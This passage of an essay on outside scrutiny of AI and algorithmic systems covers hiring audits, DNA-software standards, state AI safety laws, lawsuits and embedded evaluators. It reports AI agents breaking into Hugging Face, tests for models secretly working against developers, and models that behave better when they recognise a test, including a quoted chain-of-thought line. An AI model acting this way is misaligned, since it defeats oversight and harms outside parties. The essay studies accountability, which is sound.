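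The rules are looser for data that is publicly accessible on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers at nonprofits can request this data without belonging to a university, although they must meet most of the other conditions. A parents' group or a drivers' union would still usually need a partner with research experience. The group can bring its own questions to that partner, as Uber drivers did with researchers at Oxford.

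The Commission has begun to enforce researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Researchers have been able to request internal data only since the end of October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

### New York City's published hiring audits

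Anyone can read a published audit without qualifying as a researcher. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and post a summary of the audit on their websites. They must also tell candidates in the city about a tool at least ten business days before using it.

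The summary reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. It also gives the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's, the same calculation used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant could then cite the figure in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

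Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, less than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

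The city did little to detect violations. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A department that waits for complaints will hear from few applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

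### How a DNA-software audit can meet a standard

A published audit may still lack the information that the people affected need. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with software that American crime laboratories use to analyze DNA. A swab from a shoe, for example, may contain DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by their probability if he did not. A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times as probable if he contributed.

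A laboratory, the deployer here, has to test the software before using it in real cases. In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences issued ASB 018, a standard for these tests. The standard is partly meant to set limits on the samples for which a laboratory should use the software, such as how many people's DNA they may contain. The main question for a defendant is whether the software is reliable for a sample like the one in his case.

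Jin and colleagues found five test reports in a public database, more than 280 pages in all, and checked them against the standard. On a generous reading, all five could count as compliant, but none set the limits that the standard was meant to produce. The standard often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" something, which they can do without testing it.

One gap concerned the number of people whose DNA is in a mixture. In real casework, an analyst has to estimate this number and enter it into the software. In one New York City test, users guessed too low for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people, and the software wrongly suggested that some true contributors were not in the mixture. According to the report, a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested this. Two other laboratories tested the software with the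 true number, which nobody knows in a real case.

The study is better evidence of what the standard allows than of how often laboratories fall short. Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of vague rules. Three of the five reports predate the standard, only one includes a claim of compliance, and the database lacks reports from perhaps a hundred laboratories. Two of the researchers frequently testify as experts in criminal cases involving this kind of evidence.

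Even so, a vague standard can hurt defendants in court. One federal judge counted compliance with the standard in favor of admitting the software's results. Clear limits would help defendants. In two other federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range covered by the laboratory's own tests. A defense lawyer can check a sample against that range without understanding the software's mathematics.

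Jin and colleagues want standards to specify the minimum tests, and they want people outside the laboratories to help write them. Ottinger drew a similar lesson from Louisiana's air standards. The same problem could arise in hiring, where an audit can satisfy the law by reporting selection rates without testing whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

### Published safety plans

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans, but only California's SB 53 has taken effect, in January 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws were written with disasters in mind. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people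 or cause over $1 billion in damage. The published plans will therefore contain little of use to a tenant with an unfair screening score.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that includes a way to contact the company, the model's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessment, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Members of the public can report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency services office. But an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They gave confidentiality to summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney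 general can sue for these penalties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's attorney general enforces the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Outsiders could learn more from those audits than from a company's own account, if the audit standards are better than the one for DNA software.

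In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used SB 53 to challenge OpenAI, accusing it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little, since a company can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and need only be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but announced no investigation at the time.

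The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. It said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of its models, but had not done so for its new Astra models. Forlini (2026) reported the claim in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

The group made both accusations without access to a model, by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it had published, much as the lawyers in Southaven compared a turbine count with a permit rule. This is a good way for non-experts to use a disclosure law, but it works only when the promise is specific, and one official still decides whether to sue.

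In November, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). But the heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

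Private groups can use the unfair-competition law too. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a court to halt development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

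To have legal standing under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it had to divert staff time or other resources to respond to the unlawful conduct. An advocacy group that had to divert resources in this way can therefore sue even if no AI system has harmed any of its members. Both cases are weeks old, so no court has yet decided whether the companies did anything wrong.

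### What a lawsuit can force open

If a lawsuit survives the company's early attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs gain a stronger right to information than any disclosure law gives them. Through discovery, each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents, data and sworn answers from the other, if the demand is proportionate to what is at stake. Each side can also subpoena companies outside the case. A tenant suing over her score could ask for the records used to build it, internal emails about its weaknesses, and the number of voucher holders rejected.

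Discovery can also show who used a system. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against older applicants, among others. In July 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the employers that had switched on certain AI features, which few applicants could have worked out from their rejection emails. The list would help identify other applicants who could join the case.

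To reach discovery, a plaintiff must first make a plausible claim without seeing the evidence she hopes discovery will produce. Louis managed this because Judge Kelley declined to hold SafeRent's secrecy against her. Discovery is also slow and expensive, so most people need a lawyer who works for a share of the award, or a nonprofit that pays.

A company may have to disclose trade secrets in discovery, but it can ask the judge for a protective order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Many orders let both sides read ordinary confidential documents but restrict the most sensitive ones to the lawyers, the court and approved outside experts. An expert may have to examine source code on a computer with no internet connection and promise to use what she learns only in that case.

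A plaintiff's expert may therefore know exactly how a score works while the plaintiff does not. This is better than nobody on her side knowing, and Houston's teachers won their settlement partly because an expert with access could not reproduce their scores. But the expert may lack facts that the plaintiff has. The expert can see that a formula treats every past-due account alike, while a tenant may know that many of her neighbors' "debts" are billing errors by one local utility. Unless the expert thinks to ask about this, neither of them will realize that the formula is counting those errors as debts. Lawyers can reduce this risk by having experts interview affected people before examining the code, and by asking the judge to let plaintiffs see all the information about themselves.

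A protective order can also keep a fault hidden from everyone outside the case. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York City's crime laboratory to let a defense expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the code of a DNA program the laboratory had developed. Adams, who later helped write the study of the five DNA-software audits, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations. Users might not know this was happening, and it could change the result. The laboratory defended its program, which it had used in more than a thousand cases. The protective order kept Adams from showing the code to defendants in those other cases until October 2017, when Caproni lifted the order at the request of the newsroom ProPublica, which then published the code.

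## What influence do outsiders have when AI companies invite them in?

AI companies voluntarily let some outsiders in and choose who comes and on what terms, whereas in a lawsuit a judge decides which outsiders may see a company's files.

The terms on which a company invites outsiders in can give them very different kinds of influence. A company that consults people asks for their opinions and may ignore them. A paid tester looks for faults, often ones the company has asked about, and reports them to the company. Someone with a vote can change a decision even if the staff disagree. Someone who is free to publish can take a finding to the press or a regulator, but has no say in the decision itself. Outsiders often have one of these powers without the others. The crowd at DEF CON tested chatbots but had no say in whether companies released them. AIDS activists on NIH committees voted on which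 studies got funding.

### What companies did with public input

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about how commercial AI labs involved the public. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were specialists from outside the industry. The company staff liked the idea of public participation, but few could describe a project they had run themselves. The outsiders they did consult were generally subject experts, not members of the public.

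The interviewees described several obstacles to working with the public. It took time and money, few staff had been trained for it, and its benefits were hard to measure. Often no team was responsible for it, so people took it up only when a design problem arose. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, since rivals might copy it and critics might attack it. General-purpose models were especially difficult, because staff couldn't tell participants what anyone would use the model for. One interviewee remembered a public discussion of AI models in general that lacked focus and wasn't useful to the company.

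Another interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The sample was small, and Groves and colleagues recruited many interviewees because they were already interested in responsible AI. Such people should have known of participation projects if their companies had many, so the fact that they could name so few suggests these projects were rare, though some interviewees may have kept quiet about confidential work. ChatGPT came out midway through the interviews, so the study describes how things stood before most people had used a chatbot.

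In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it announced a team to develop ways of using public input. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people in different countries, comparing their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested but not others.

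In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version and found it less biased on a standard test and about as capable. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its training rules.

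Public input has therefore modestly changed some decisions. In both cases, the company chose the topic, interpreted the answers and decided which ones to use. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks about disability, but nobody asked them whether the company should build a more powerful chatbot.

### Participation without power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, described public participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from "manipulation" at the bottom to "citizen control" at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism because officials could listen and then do what they had already planned. Groves and colleagues used this ladder to rank the methods their interviewees mentioned, with surveys near the bottom and citizens' juries near the top. But a citizens' jury belongs near the top only if the company has to follow its verdict.

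Critics call it "participation washing" when people are involved to make a decision look legitimate but aren't allowed to change it. They also object that participants may be doing unpaid work, since a company can use their fault reports to improve a product it sells. One interviewee worried that companies would claim to be fair because "we talked to some Black people" who had approved. Companies may then tell the next person who objects that her community has already been consulted.

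Defenders of consultation can reply that it reveals harms the staff would have missed, as the SPARRA workshops in Scotland seem to have done. A company can fix such problems without giving up any power, and the people affected benefit.

The reply is convincing when the company wants the fault fixed, but much weaker when the fix would be expensive or the company profits from what people are complaining about. The people consulted would have more influence if they could publish their advice and the company's response to it. A few outside organizations obtained roughly these rights in late 2026, though all of them are made up of specialists.

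### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have used specialist testers for years. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 covered risks including deception and hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is too late. A model can do damage while it is still inside the company, long before its release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Safety also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester who sees only the finished model can't check.

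In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. In October Anthropic opened its offices to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and report their conclusions.

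METR's reports in November showed how much the public must still take on trust when AI companies invite evaluators in. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Evaluators who see more confidential information may therefore end up with more evidence they can't share. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe the important gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier pilot with four companies, reported that the redacted information had not been important to its conclusions, apart from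 exceptions it noted.

METR also publicly disagreed with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check on the company. Gyges wrote that METR had too few staff, that its authority depended on Anthropic's permission, and that some of its employees had close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR had disclosed. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wider doubts about evaluators'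 independence and the science they rely on.

The public disagreement in November counts against the charge that METR would simply approve whatever it found, but the objection about authority still holds. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. In Bovens's terms, METR can question the company and judge its answers, but it can't impose consequences and can only inform people who might. Its November findings reached some of those people, and critics of automated AI research cited them in calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

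### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. The nonprofit research lab Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its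 main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Its risk assessments | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for six staff over four months | Two reports | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by employees |
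| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model and records from one training run | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | One report | Non-public information and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Lessons from the work as it goes on | Confidential information |

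OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, and it limits what they can publish from employees' remarks. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. The team can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

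Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but can't publish anything about it. So the public will learn least about the models that embedded evaluators were supposed to open to scrutiny. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce has promised to list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

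None of this is the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, and Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had confined it to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

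No law required OpenAI to invite outsiders, and Mowshowitz is right to welcome the program while holding the company to its earlier promise. The evaluators also did well to secure the right to describe their restrictions, so readers can see where the findings are weak. But no group in the table represents users, workers or anyone else on whom companies use AI.

### Dangers that nobody has experienced

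Companies chose specialists because the evaluators are studying whether a model might deceive the people who oversee it, and ordinary users know little about this. Chloé de Canson's case for listening to patients depended on their shared experience of an illness. A user who catches a chatbot lying has experienced only a failed deception, and she couldn't report a successful one because she wouldn't have noticed it.

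Specialists have trouble measuring the danger too, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2 percent of real tasks and on 2 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize, but never on a test it recognizes. The rate that evaluators see is then

observed rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

If the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests, evaluators observe a rate of 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. If the next model recognizes 99 percent, they observe 0.02 percent. The new model looks ten times safer although it behaves just as badly in real use.

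In October 2026, Apollo Research tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and found that it misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned far more often that it might be in a test. In one case, its written reasoning included "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo was therefore less confident that the improvement was real.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. It is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on safety tests is safe or has only learned to pass them. She wants the evidence published because a field can't develop standards from private judgments. Her argument is also a reason to worry about METR's redactions, since other specialists can't check its reasoning either.

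The Cumbrian and AIDS cases suggest that outside criticism deserves most attention when specialists are new to a problem. If so, it deserves attention here. But the critics need relevant knowledge, and it isn't obvious who has it. People who catch cheats for a living may have some. A restaurant inspector, for example, knows that kitchens are cleaner when the owner expects her. She might ask how many of a company's tests a model could have anticipated. But she couldn't say how to build a test that the model wouldn't recognize, and her experience with cooks might not apply to software.

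### Four roles for laypeople

Laypeople could decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values as well as measurement. Britain has a precedent in nuclear power. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, the safety regulator published the levels of risk it considered tolerable and invited comments. It proposed that a large industrial plant should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year.

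A citizens' panel could choose a similar figure for AI, but nobody could yet show whether a company was meeting it. For now the panel would do better to decide what should happen when experts are unsure. For example, METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. The panel could decide whether a plausible crossing should be enough to trigger precautions or whether someone should have to prove it first. That choice depends on how people weigh a delay against a disaster, and METR's staff have no special authority on that.

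Choosing what evaluators investigate would take less technical knowledge than designing the tests, which specialists would still do. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern how models behave during training and inside the company. A panel of parents or nurses might instead want to know whether a chatbot encourages lonely teenagers to depend on it, or how often it gives confident advice about the wrong drug. But evaluators already have more to do than they have time for and might not get to the panel's questions, so the panel would need a guaranteed share of their time.

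A seat on an oversight board would give laypeople a vote. American hospitals have had such seats for decades. Federal rules require every board that reviews research on human subjects to include someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. One person can satisfy both requirements, so a board may have only one outsider, whom the other members can easily outvote. Two people Groves and colleagues interviewed pointed to the FDA's requirement to involve patients in developing medical devices as a model for AI.

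A lay member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could read the unredacted Transluce report. She would have a vote, but she presumably could not publish what she read. She would also need enough technical knowledge to understand the report, and the AIDS activists acquired theirs through years of study. A board could let her hire her own technical adviser, but the adviser would need access to the same documents.

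Outsiders can already check a company's conduct against its published promises, as the Midas Project did with the safety framework that California law requires OpenAI to publish. Altman's promise of access is harder to check because he didn't define "employee-like". Any reader can tell that employees don't usually need permission to talk to one another, but OpenAI can still present its pilot as a first step toward keeping the promise. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher the company had fired, said on X that it was quietly walking the promise back.

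### Who pays and who speaks for whom

Evaluation by specialists is expensive. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Together that is about $1.1 million a day, slightly more than OpenAI's entire 2023 grant program for democratic input. These are different companies funding different kinds of work, but the specialist evaluation is getting far more money than the public input program did.

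*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Lay participants face a harder choice, because only people with free time and money can afford to take part unpaid, but those paid by the company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A fund that several companies had to pay into but none controlled would reduce this problem for both evaluators and lay participants.

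Pay doesn't prevent exhaustion. A couple of the people whom Groves and colleagues invited to an interview declined, citing burnout, and these were paid staff. Reading technical reports at night for years would be even harder for a volunteer with a job and children. Boards can rotate their members to spread the work, but then people leave just as they are learning to tell a good answer from an evasive one. Paying members for fewer hours over a longer term would preserve more of that knowledge.

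It is also hard to say whom a lay member represents. AIDS activists could at least claim to speak for people with one disease, though even they disagreed about that claim. A general-purpose chatbot affects people in nearly every country and occupation. Choosing panel members at random would stop a company from picking people friendly to it, but a random panel of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The people a system harms most may belong to such a group.

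A union or patients' association can choose its own representative and replace her if she stops listening, which a company's survey respondents can't do. But it speaks only for its members, whose interests may conflict with other people's. Nurses might want a hospital to keep a record of every AI recommendation they override, to protect themselves in a dispute, while patients might not want more of their medical details stored. A board that had to weigh both concerns would need representatives of both groups, each chosen by its own group rather than by the hospital or the developer.
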